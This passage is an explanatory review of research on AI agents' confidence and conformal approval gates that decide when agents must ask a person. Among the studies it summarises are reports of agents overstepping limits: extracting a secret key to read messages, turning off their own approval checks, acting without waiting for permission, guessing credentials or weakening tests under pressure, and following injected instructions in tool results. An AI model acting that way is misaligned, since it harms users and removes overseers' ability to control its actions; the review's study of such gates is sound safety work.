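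To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the hint and found which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Qwen3.5-9B, Mixtral 8x7B, Mistral Small and Llama 4 Maverick were overconfident in 75% to 92% of conditions, while Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, although average actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments.

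These self-estimates are indirect and assume that a model responds to its own doubt as it would to a stated accuracy. Some of the escalation curves also rise and fall, so one escalation rate can match several accuracies.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behavior of two models. They treated a wrong answer as four times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They counted how often each model made the better choice under this rule.

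| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs by itself had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B but improved GPT-5-mini by 11 points, although the paper's introduction says it has no effect. More reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B, because the model predicted better but also escalated less.

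The most effective method was fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. The model then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film ratings, which the training had left out. Without the hint, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of 4, where the made-up figure matters most, it was right 48% to 68% of the time. A deployed agent trained this way therefore still needs a source for its accuracy figure.

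Training used cost ratios from 2 to 50, which gave cut-offs from 50% to 98%. All of these are below the 99.8% certainty required in the running example with a perfect reviewer.

### Calibration or ranking

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for deciding which answers to accept. They think the trade-off in selective prediction depends on whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

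We can test this on the running example with two invented scores. Score A is calibrated but ranks poorly. It gives a risk of 1% to 2,000 actions, 20 of them harmful, and a risk of 0.375% to 8,000 actions, 30 of them harmful. Score B ranks well but is a hundred times too low. It gives a risk of 0.1% to 400 actions, 40 of them harmful, and a risk of 0.001% to 9,600 actions, 10 of them harmful. The table compares the 0.2% cut-off from the cost formula with a conformal threshold set on 10,000 such actions with a budget of 0.12%. It uses the running example's costs and assumes a perfect reviewer.

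| Score | Reviews, conformal threshold | Daily cost | Reviews, cost cut-off | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calibrated, ranks poorly | 10,000 | $20,000 | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| B: far too low, ranks well | 400 | $10,800 | 0 | $50,000 |

Luo and colleagues are right about the conformal threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so score B works well and score A forces a review of everything. But the cost formula compares the score's value with 0.2%, and with score B it never triggers a review.

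Calibration also matters when a gate ranks actions by expected loss. If the software scored the $50,000 payment in the earlier example at 0.001% instead of 0.01%, the payment's expected loss would appear to be $0.50 instead of $5. It would then rank below the calendar invitation, which has an expected loss of $1, even though the order of the two risk scores would be unchanged.

Luo and colleagues based a training method on their argument. It rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones by an amount that depends on where the answer's stated confidence ranks among 1,536 answers. The amount is about 7.9 for the most confident answer, 0.7 for one in the middle and almost nothing for the least confident. They compared it with a method that rewards only right answers and with one that also penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions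 that require combining several facts. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The confidence columns cover only questions that all three models got right or all three got wrong.

| Training rewards | Calibration error | Accuracy on the most confident 10% | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.56 | 45.5% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
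| Right answers and calibration | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Ranking | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.89 | 0.52 |

The best-calibrated model's confidence was close to its accuracy on average, but hardly differed between right and wrong answers, so the model was not the best at choosing which answers to keep.

They also tested the models on medical exam questions, where each model got between 57% and 59% right overall, and set a threshold meant to give 75% accuracy. The model trained on ranking answered 38 of the 1,273 test questions (3.0%) and got 30 right (78.9%). The model trained on calibration answered 18 (1.4%) and got 13 right (72.2%), which missed the target. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance. With either model, a person would have to handle at least 97% of the questions.

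### Confidence over a long run

An agent's run can include dozens of actions, and one bad step can spoil it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of large software changes. A second copy of the same model either estimated the chance of success before the run or judged the finished code afterwards.

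| Model | Tasks completed | Average predicted success, afterwards | AUROC before the run | AUROC afterwards | AUROC when told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC columns may be due to chance. Still, the judges surprisingly did no better after seeing the code. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code made the judges more confident. During the run, confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

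Telling the judge to find bugs made it less overconfident. In one case, an ordinary judge gave a one-line fix that later failed an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting judge noticed that later code would still drop the new field and gave it 25%. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a related effect, in which agents recognise and correct some of their own misaligned actions when they have to look for reasons against them. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-hunting prompt lowered confidence by the same amount on good and bad code. The prompt reduced its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, while rescaling the ordinary estimates reduced it to 0.01. Rescaling cannot improve how well the estimates rank good code above bad code.

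Agreement between models was a poor signal too. Before the runs, the three models made the same prediction 87% of the time about whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In the queueing experiments by Saketos and colleagues, agreement between repeated answers from a single model tracked accuracy on mathematics but not on medical questions.

Models are also overconfident outside coding. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) measured eight models on multi-step tasks and found that all were generally overconfident about their progress and the outcome. Even after a task ended, their calibration errors ranged from 9.2% to 35.4%. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares ways to combine the confidence at each step into one number for the run. For ReAct, a standard agent design that alternates reasoning and actions, the calibration error was 0.306 using the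 last step's confidence, 0.286 using the average across steps and 0.255 using the lowest.

Stated confidence improves with training. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. Each step earned a reward of $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the true probability of success. The tests used household chores described in text (ALFWorld), text adventures (TextWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop).

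| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC from step number and output length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

In two of the three environments, a predictor that used only the step number and output length beat the trained model, probably because runs that go badly tend to last longer. Some of the improvement remained after Hathidara removed the effect of both. In live tests on ALFWorld, the trained agent predicted from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. An approval gate needs this second ability because it has to pick out dangerous steps, not just difficult tasks.

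Hathidara also tried a ranking reward on WebShop. Its AUROC was 0.845, compared with 0.864 for the calibration reward, a difference within the margin of error. The advantage that Luo and colleagues found for ranking rewards may therefore depend on the task.

Developers who can see token probabilities, the model's own probabilities for each word or word fragment it writes, can use them without extra computation. Before training, they predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments. After training, their AUROC was 0.399 on TextWorld and 0.430 on WebShop, worse than guessing, because the model had become most certain on steps of runs that failed. A deployer who used this signal would have to check it again after every model update. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes using token probabilities from the entire run, since existing methods typically use only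 the last action.

A developer could also train a risk head, a small classifier that turns a model's internal activity into a risk score. According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and analyses of its internal activity indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. A risk head might detect that awareness, but the awareness would be absent when the model makes an honest mistake.

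### Why right answers are a poor proxy for safe actions

Question-answering tests measure whether an answer is right, and most agent tests measure whether a task succeeds. But an agent can succeed by doing something harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated case in which a user asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking, the model extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. That step could count as safe under a score that predicts task success.

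Harm is also much rarer than error. The medical exam models got over 40% of questions wrong, so 1,000 questions give more than 400 errors for testing a score. In the running example, 1,000 actions include only about five harmful ones.

People disagree about when an agent should ask, so there is no answer key as there is for exam questions. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged 156 short scenarios in which an agent could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They were unanimous on only 79. A calibration set of past actions would contain the same kind of disagreement, and the bound would cover only what the labellers counted as harm.

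### Whether agents ask unprompted

Pochampally also tested whether models ask the user as often when carrying out a task as they choose to when judging a proposed action. Ten models judged 48 of the scenarios and then worked through the same scenarios with simulated tools. All ten asked less often when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of judgments but asked in only 4.2% of tasks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 40.0% to 6.7%. The cause is unclear because the tool version also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission. Still, a developer who tests an agent by asking what it would do may expect far more approval requests than users will get.

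Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the largest drop, also agreed with the students more often than any other model. Yet in 12 pairs of scenarios that differed mainly in how much was at stake, it was equally willing to act in both. A simple rule based on risky words agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models, although Pochampally wrote it after seeing the scenarios. Rewording the question without changing its meaning changed how often GPT-OSS-20B chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

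The models did much better with written rules. When a policy stated exactly which actions needed approval, the three models that Pochampally tested chose correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as waiting for the user's input on consequential decisions. To show how much a written policy adds, its system card reports tests of agents with and without a policy that lists when to ask for confirmation, in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

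| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy cut the older model's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths, but Astra without a policy was safer overall than the older model with one. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer.

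To estimate how Astra behaves in ordinary use, OpenAI had it replay 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of them, or 0.063%. A risk budget would have to be below that rate to have any effect, and setting one that low requires a record of about 1,600 tasks. No approval threshold protects a deployer whose agent can turn approval off, as Astra did in one flagged case. The user wanted a helper that would run hourly, fix failing tests and merge the results. Without asking, Astra gave the helper every available action in its connected chat, source-control and task systems and turned off approval for individual actions.

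A model may also ask for permission and then act without waiting for an answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. Astra tried to ask the user for permission to take certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised the messages as automated. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently with real systems.

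Pressure from users makes agents less careful. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models in 1,072 scenarios in which a simulated user pushes for a result for up to four turns. On average, the models behaved unsafely in 47.1% of episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in under 10%, and Llama 3.3 70B in over 80%. In one episode, an agent checked a building permit and found that a fire inspection was still pending. After two more messages urging it to keep going, it moved the permit to final closeout without the required confirmation from a supervisor. A prompt that stressed the limits of the agent's authority helped most models, but less so when the danger came from misleading information.

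Coding agents also have trouble recognising when they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes details from programming and database tasks and scores agents on whether they ask for them without asking needless questions. No leading model recovered more than a fraction of the performance it had with full information. Some were confident in wrong beliefs, while others noticed their uncertainty and made the error anyway. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the score improved its questions and its results, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) blocks coding agents with deliberate faults and access restrictions. Some agents responded by trying to guess credentials or weaken tests.

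An agent's memory can change how often it asks for approval. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to delete a file from a development machine without asking for confirmation. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". The user later asks the agent to remove a step that applies access rules to stored data. Without the note, the agent behaved safely in all ten trials, for instance by warning that the change could leave access less restricted. With the note, the agent has a written instruction not to ask, based on one low-stakes chore. A calibration set recorded before the agent saved such notes would not represent its later behavior.

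## Experiments: conformal gates around agents

Several research groups have built conformal thresholds into systems that plan or act. Their experiments show how much work a gate lets through while keeping a chosen rate within budget, and whether that rate measures the harm a deployer cares about. The systems bound different things, from one field of a tool call to a whole run.

### Robots that ask for help

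*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a robot planner with a conformal rule for when to ask a person. In one example, a user tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, and one is metal. A language model writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter from A to E, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's confidence score.

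KnowNo sets its confidence threshold using recorded scenarios in which the researchers marked the correct step. To keep the correct step among the options in 90% of new scenarios, it picks a threshold that the correct step's confidence reaches in about 90% of the recorded ones. In a new scenario, it drops every option below the threshold. If one option is left, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person to choose. For example, with a threshold of 0.2, the robot asks when its confidence is 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, but acts alone when those confidences are 0.90 and 0.05.

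If the person always chooses correctly, the robot fails only when the correct step falls below the threshold, so a bound on how often that happens also bounds the task failure rate. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and wanted the bound to hold for 99% of calibration sets. At those settings, guaranteeing 85% success requires calibrating for about 89%. Even if the model made no mistakes on the 400 scenarios, the data could not support a failure limit below about 1.1%.

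Because the steps of a task depend on one another, KnowNo treats the whole task as one case and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in any of the correct steps. If the lowest passes the threshold, they all do, so the robot can apply the same threshold at every step without knowing what comes next. Each step in the recorded tasks followed only correct steps, and the same is true of new tasks if the helper never makes a mistake. But a helper who mistakenly picks the metal bowl puts the robot in a situation that the recorded tasks don't cover.

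In tests on simulated and real robots, KnowNo reached its target success rates with 10% to 24% less help than the methods it was compared with. But the guarantee depends on the helper being right. If the robot asks for help on half its tasks and the helper is wrong 10% of the time, a 15% limit on failures rises to 20%.

In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) describe KnowNo as a way to bound risk when nothing can verify individual actions. For example, a robot has no sensor that can detect which bowl the user meant. Samani and Atkeson point out that when an independent check exists, such as a program that tests a plan against the rules of the task, it can stop every invalid plan, however often the model produces one.

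### A gate for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian takes the user's goal, the screenshot, the recent history and the proposed action, and outputs a risk score from 0 to 1 for that action. It has to score the specific action because the same screen can contain a "Cancel" button and a "Confirm Transfer" button. The Guardian combines a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model with a small risk head, which the researchers trained on 1,588 examples.

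The conformal rule sets the threshold, and actions that score below it run. The rest go to a second model, the Diagnostician, which explains the danger and decides whether to abort, tell the agent to reflect, or ask the user to confirm. In one test, the user wanted a document of passwords shared through a link that let anyone edit it, and the system aborted. In another, the agent was about to press a one-tap purchase button, and the system asked the user to confirm. Both models receive the user's original goal separately from the text on the screen, so a pop-up with false instructions cannot replace it.

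The main test used 150 tasks in 29 apps. In a third of the tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, on-screen text is meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest, the agent is likely to make a dangerous mistake. The table compares gates around an agent called AutoGLM.

| Gate | Harmful steps executed, share of all steps | Harmful steps, share of executed steps | "Goal achievement" |
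|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.58% | 6.42% | 44.4% |
| Safety prompt | 4.30% | 7.51% | 45.5% |
| Keyword rules | 24.37% | 22.59% | 47.5% |
| Second model as critic | 4.30% | 7.97% | 46.5% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% | 79.8% |

The paper's appendix defines goal achievement as the share of steps that the system executed, so the rise from 44.4% to 79.8% doesn't mean that the agent finished more tasks. By this definition, an agent with no gate should score 100%. The harm figures don't fit their definitions either. Harmful steps can't be a smaller share of executed steps than of all steps, yet they are for the keyword rules and two other agents in the comparison.

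In a separate test, Feng and colleagues counted how many of 20 harmless tasks AutoGLM completed. It completed six on its own and eight with CORA, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A budget the agent already met

Feng and colleagues give a 5% budget for their tests of CORA's components but not for the main comparison. If the same budget applied there, the ungated agent already met it, with a harm rate of 3.58%. With a calibration set that resembled these tasks, the gate would then have let every action run, as in the earlier open-gate example. CORA presumably kept stopping actions because its threshold was set using different tasks. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover this test.

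The component tests show more directly what the calibration did. They used 1,075 held-out actions, and the table converts the published percentages into counts.

| Setting | Actions run | Harmful actions run |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 922 | 6 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.9 | 957 | 20 |
| Conformal threshold of 0.952 | 967 | 26 |
| Conformal threshold and Diagnostician | 1,003 | 61 |

The conformal threshold let 45 more actions run than a fixed threshold of 0.5 did, and 20 of them were harmful. Feng and colleagues count the extra actions as an advantage because harm stayed at 2.42%, well within the budget. At the running example's prices, skipping those 45 reviews would save $90, but even the weak reviewer, who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, would have prevented about $2,700 of harm by doing them. The conformal rule sets the most permissive threshold the budget allows, so a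 large harm budget can produce a looser gate than a developer's guess would.

The last row comes from a separate test of the Diagnostician, in which harm reached 5.67% and exceeded the budget. If both tests used the same 1,075 actions, the Diagnostician released 36 actions that the threshold had stopped, and 35 of those were harmful. The conformal proof covers only actions that run because they score below the threshold, not those that run later because a second model or a person approves them.

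Feng and colleagues also misstate the bound at one point. They write that a budget of 1% ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. That would be a limit on selective risk, but their equations limit the executed-harm rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and executed. In the main comparison, CORA meets a 5% limit on the executed-harm rate (4.37%) but not on selective risk (5.34%). Whether CORA made the agent safer also depends on the measure, because selective risk fell from 6.42% to 5.34% while the executed-harm rate rose from 3.58% to 4.37%.

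CORA did choose better responses to harmful steps. It scored 85.3% on macro-F1, which combines missed and mistaken responses, compared with 39.6% for the ungated agent. Most of that gain probably comes from training the Diagnostician rather than from the threshold. The scoring key is also debatable, because it accepts only "reflect" as a response to an agent's own mistake, so asking the user to confirm the one-tap purchase would count as an error.

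CORA interrupted 19.2% of steps in the harmful tasks but only 0.4% in a matching set of 150 harmless ones, which is promising for deployments where most tasks are harmless. This low rate of false alarms did not hold on MobileRisk, another benchmark, where CORA caught 76.5% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 53.9% of the safe ones. The researchers don't report how many interruptions led to a question to the user, so the human workload is unknown.

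### A separate budget for each field

An attacker who changes only the payee of a payment gets the money. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) sorts the fields of tool calls into roles. Target fields, such as a payee or an email recipient, determine where something goes. Other roles include credentials, commands and content. A field is violated when untrusted text, for instance in a web page, changes its value against the user's intent.

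As with rare groups of actions, an overall limit is much looser for a rare role. If $p_r$ is the share of fields that have role $r$, and $V_r$ is the share of those fields that are violated and get past the gate, an overall budget of α guarantees only that

$$V_r \le \frac{\alpha}{p_r}$$

Target fields made up about 12% of all fields in the tests, so a 1% overall budget permits violations in about 8% of them. Guaranteeing 1% for target fields would take an overall budget of 0.12%. Rahman and colleagues prove that a gate can't avoid this penalty if its record contains only overall harm. Two deployments can have identical records even if one has all its violations in payees and the other has all of them in harmless text.

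Their solution is to calibrate a separate threshold for each role. They tested it by replaying recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two benchmarks in which tool results contain an attacker's instructions. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, office, Slack and travel tasks, a gate with a 10% overall budget let through violations in 10.5% of GPT-4o's target fields. A gate with a separate budget for each role let none through. On InjecAgent, a gate with the same 10% overall budget kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target field.

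Those comparisons favour the new method because its budget for target fields was much stricter than 10%. Rahman and colleagues also compared it with four single-threshold gates calibrated to a 1% budget for target fields. Each gate either exceeded that budget, by up to 20 percentage points, or reduced completed tasks to 0.4% for one model. The new method's separate thresholds kept violations between 0% and 0.3%, but the agents completed only 9.4% to 14.9% of their tasks.

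Even this result depended on a risk score that compared each field with the attacker's goal, which is unavailable to any deployed gate. A realistic score, which compares the field with the untrusted text and with the user's request, had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.93 for the score that used the attacker's goal. The table gives averages over the six models with the realistic score.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when the gate rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed when it restores trusted values | Benign fields changed or blocked |
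|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold for each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal, one overall budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Conformal, separate budget for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The fixed threshold is a simplified version of an earlier defence and has no guarantee, but it stopped most attacks and let the agent finish far more tasks. If attackers targeted every run, separate conformal budgets would be worth the lost work only if a successful attack did more harm than about eight unfinished tasks. If they targeted one run in 1,000, it would have to do more harm than about 8,000 unfinished tasks. Restoring trusted values instead of rejecting the whole call reduces the loss considerably, but only works if the gate has a trusted value for the field.

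Separating the roles mattered more than the conformal correction. The researchers switched models and types of attack without changing the thresholds, and tested eight new conditions with a 2% budget. Ordinary fixed thresholds for each role and conformal thresholds both met the budget in all eight. The correction helped after the researchers recalibrated on the new data. Conformal thresholds then met the budget 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for fixed ones.

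A gate can become nearly useless even while its bound holds. In a harder attack, where the attacker's value no longer appeared word for word in the text, the AUROC of one text-matching score fell to 0.39, worse than guessing. Recalibrated thresholds kept average violations at 0.04%, but only by changing or blocking 84% of benign fields.

The benchmarks also contain far more attacks than ordinary use would. Attackers had tampered with 85% to 94% of the target fields. If they tampered with only one in 1,000, a gate that let every attack through would have a violation rate of 0.1% and still meet a 1% budget. Rahman and colleagues therefore suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which limits the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are.

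Credentials were too rare to have a separate bound. Each calibration set had between 0 and 22 credential fields, and the six models together produced about 91. A 1% bound at 95% confidence needs about 300 fields, so 91 support a bound of about 3%. The researchers pooled credentials with target and command fields to get a 1% bound for the group, but pooling brings back the original problem, because credentials could account for all the violations in the group. A fixed rule against taking credentials from untrusted text would need no calibration data.

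Even with enough data, the guarantee covers only the values of fields. An agent can still call the wrong tool, leave out a necessary action or do things in the wrong order.

### Certifying a whole run

Small risks add up over a run. If each of 100 steps has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, and the steps are independent, the chance that the run does some harm is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

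A gate could keep its executed-harm rate at 0.1% and still allow harm in almost one long run in ten. The share of long runs with harm can be as low as 0.1%, if the harmful steps all fall in the same few runs, and it can never exceed 10%.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, instead put the bound on whole runs. Their system gives each step a risk score $S_j$ and combines the scores with the same formula:

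$$S_{\text{run}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{T}(1 - S_j)$$

Two steps with scores of 0.2 and 0.3 give a run score of 0.44. The system accepts the run if the run's score is below a conformal threshold. Otherwise, it abstains, searches again, uses a safer tool or sends the run to a person. Steps within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the proof only requires whole runs to be exchangeable.

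They also prove that checking only the final answer can miss failures earlier in the run. Let $A$ be 1 if the system accepts the run, $V$ be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and $U$ be 1 if something went wrong earlier, such as a search that returned the wrong document. The rate of accepted failures is

$$\mathbb{E}[AV] + \mathbb{E}[A(1-V)U]$$

A gate calibrated on final answers controls only the first term. The second term covers runs where the answer looks fine but rests on a bad source or a failed tool call. It can be large even when the first term is close to zero.

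Opoku and Banahene tested this with an 8% limit on accepted failures. In each test, searching for information or using tools became harder partway through. The table compares a gate that scores only the final answer with the full system, which also gives more weight to recorded runs that resemble the current ones.

| Test | Accepted failures, final answer only | Accepted failures, full system | Interventions, final answer only | Interventions, full system |
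|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tool chain | 10.4% | 0.6% | 56.8% | 67.7% |
| Simulated search and tools | 10.4% | 0.3% | 75.1% | 85.2% |
| Search in public text | 31.7% | about 0% | 45.1% | 68.6% |
| Question answering | 12.2% | 1.0% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| "Live" agent | 35.5% | 5.5% | 56.4% | 86.4% |

The failure rates are for the harder period, while the intervention rates in the first two rows cover the whole test. In the question-answering test, scoring the whole run reduced accepted failures from 12.2% to 1.0% with about the same number of interventions, so the improvement didn't come from intervening more often. In the other tests, the full system also intervened more often.

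The tests are simpler than their names suggest. The first two use simulated data, and the other three use passages and questions from SQuAD, a public reading-comprehension dataset. Even the "live" agent is a script that searches for a passage and sometimes counts something, without calling a language model. The results show that the method can catch failures researchers build into a test, but not whether it would catch a real agent's failures.

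The theorem limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, and the 5.5% in the last row may be the same quantity. If so, about 40% of the accepted runs were failures, because the system accepted only 13.6% of runs in that test. Searches failed in 91.4% of tasks during the harder period, so the system was right to intervene often, but a user who received an accepted answer would still have had little reason to trust it.

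The method has a more serious limitation for agents that send email or spend money. Its loss is zero whenever the system intervenes, even if an earlier step has already done harm. This works for a question-answering system that shows the user nothing until the end, but if an agent leaks a customer list by email at step 12 and the gate rejects the run at step 20, the loss is still zero.

### Harm from combined steps

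*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) counts everything that happens before the gate stops a run. In its example, an agent opens a confidential certificate, saves one of its fields in a note and then emails the note to someone outside the organisation. The email looks harmless if the gate has no information about where the note came from. The loss is 1 if the executed part of the run contains any harmful event, even if the gate intervenes later.

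The threshold is set by replaying recorded runs. Each run is stopped before its first action that scores above a candidate threshold, then checked for harm that had already occurred. A higher threshold lets each run continue at least as far, so the loss can only stay the same or rise, as the conformal proof requires.

They compared this with a gate that limits the rate of harmful steps, using 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. A run's harmful-step rate is 1 divided by the number of executed actions if the run did harm, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen2.5 and a 5% budget, the harmful-step rate was 2.7% with the step-rate gate, but 13.3% of runs still did harm, the same as with no gate. A gate calibrated on whole runs reduced that to 3.5%.

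The improvement came with a large drop in completed tasks. At the 5% budget, the run-level gate stopped about 52% of Qwen2.5's runs, and the agent completed about 17% of its tasks, compared with 43.6% without a gate. With Qwen3, the gate stopped 99% of runs, and the agent completed almost no tasks.

A gate with poor information has to stop so many runs because it stops harmless ones along with the harmful. Let $p$ be the share of runs that would do harm with no gate. If the gate can't tell harmful runs from harmless ones at all, it stops both at the same rate, so it must stop at least $1 - \alpha/p$ of all runs to keep harm within the budget $\alpha$. With $p$ = 13.3% and $\alpha$ = 5%, that is 62%. For the running example, with 0.5% harm and a 0.1% budget, the formula gives 80%, which matches the random gate that escalated 8,000 of 10,000 actions.

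Yu and colleagues tried to give the gate better information by tracing where data came from. Their system links an action to earlier ones that involve the same file, account or exact text, then calculates the risk score from only the linked steps. In runs they constructed to test this, the system stopped every leak and no harmless runs, while a gate that used the full history stopped a third of the harmless runs.

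On AgentDojo, however, choosing the same number of earlier steps at random worked about as well as tracing the data. The score is a sum of fixed weights, and any private record in the history raises it, even one unrelated to the current action. Removing records at random therefore also prevents false alarms. The traced links are easy to break because they depend on identifiers and exact text. When the researchers hid both in the constructed leaks, a gate that kept its old threshold prevented none of them.

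### Argument, action or run

A bound on runs is closest to what a user cares about, which is whether the agent did any harm while carrying out a task. It requires about as much data as a bound on actions with the same effect. If each run has 100 steps, limiting harm to 1% of runs takes at least 99 labelled runs, or 9,900 actions. Reaching the same limit with a bound on actions means limiting harm to 0.01% of actions, which takes at least 9,999 labelled actions.

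But runs have the same averaging problem as actions. If only 1% of runs involve a payment, a 1% budget for all runs would allow harm in every payment run. A deployer worried about payments can calibrate on payment runs alone and count a loss whenever money goes to the wrong payee. At a 1% budget, this takes 99 labelled payment runs, which is feasible for a common task but not for a rare one. For credentials and other rare fields, a fixed rule is more practical.

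A bound on single actions is the easiest to apply because the gate can decide on each action immediately and let the run continue. It suits agents whose actions are mostly independent and similar in value, such as one that answers separate support tickets. It works least well for the certificate leak, where the harm depends on several actions together.

| System | What the bound covers | Source of the labels | Human reviewer | How often the gate intervened |
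|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | A whole task | Researchers marked the correct steps | Assumed to be always right | 10% to 24% less help than other methods |
| CORA | One action | Mostly a language model | None | 19.2% of steps in harmful tasks, 0.4% in harmless ones |
| Role budgets | One field | Match with the attacker's goal | None | 30.6% of benign fields |
| ToolChain-CRC | A whole run | Simulation or scripted checks | None | 58% to 86% of runs |
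| G-CARB | A run up to the point where it stops | Fixed matching rules | None | About 52% of runs with Qwen2.5, 99% with Qwen3 |

The labels in most of these experiments came from software, and any labeling mistakes carry over to the bound. CORA's judge, a Qwen model, was instructed to count an action as harmless when the evidence was insufficient. Feng and colleagues say it agreed well with human annotators but give no figure. If such a judge missed half the harmful actions at every risk level, a certified limit of 5% would really be about 10%. Samani and Atkeson describe a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 checked plans for rearranging blocks and accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. Current models are much better judges, but a deployer would still need people to check a sample of the labels.

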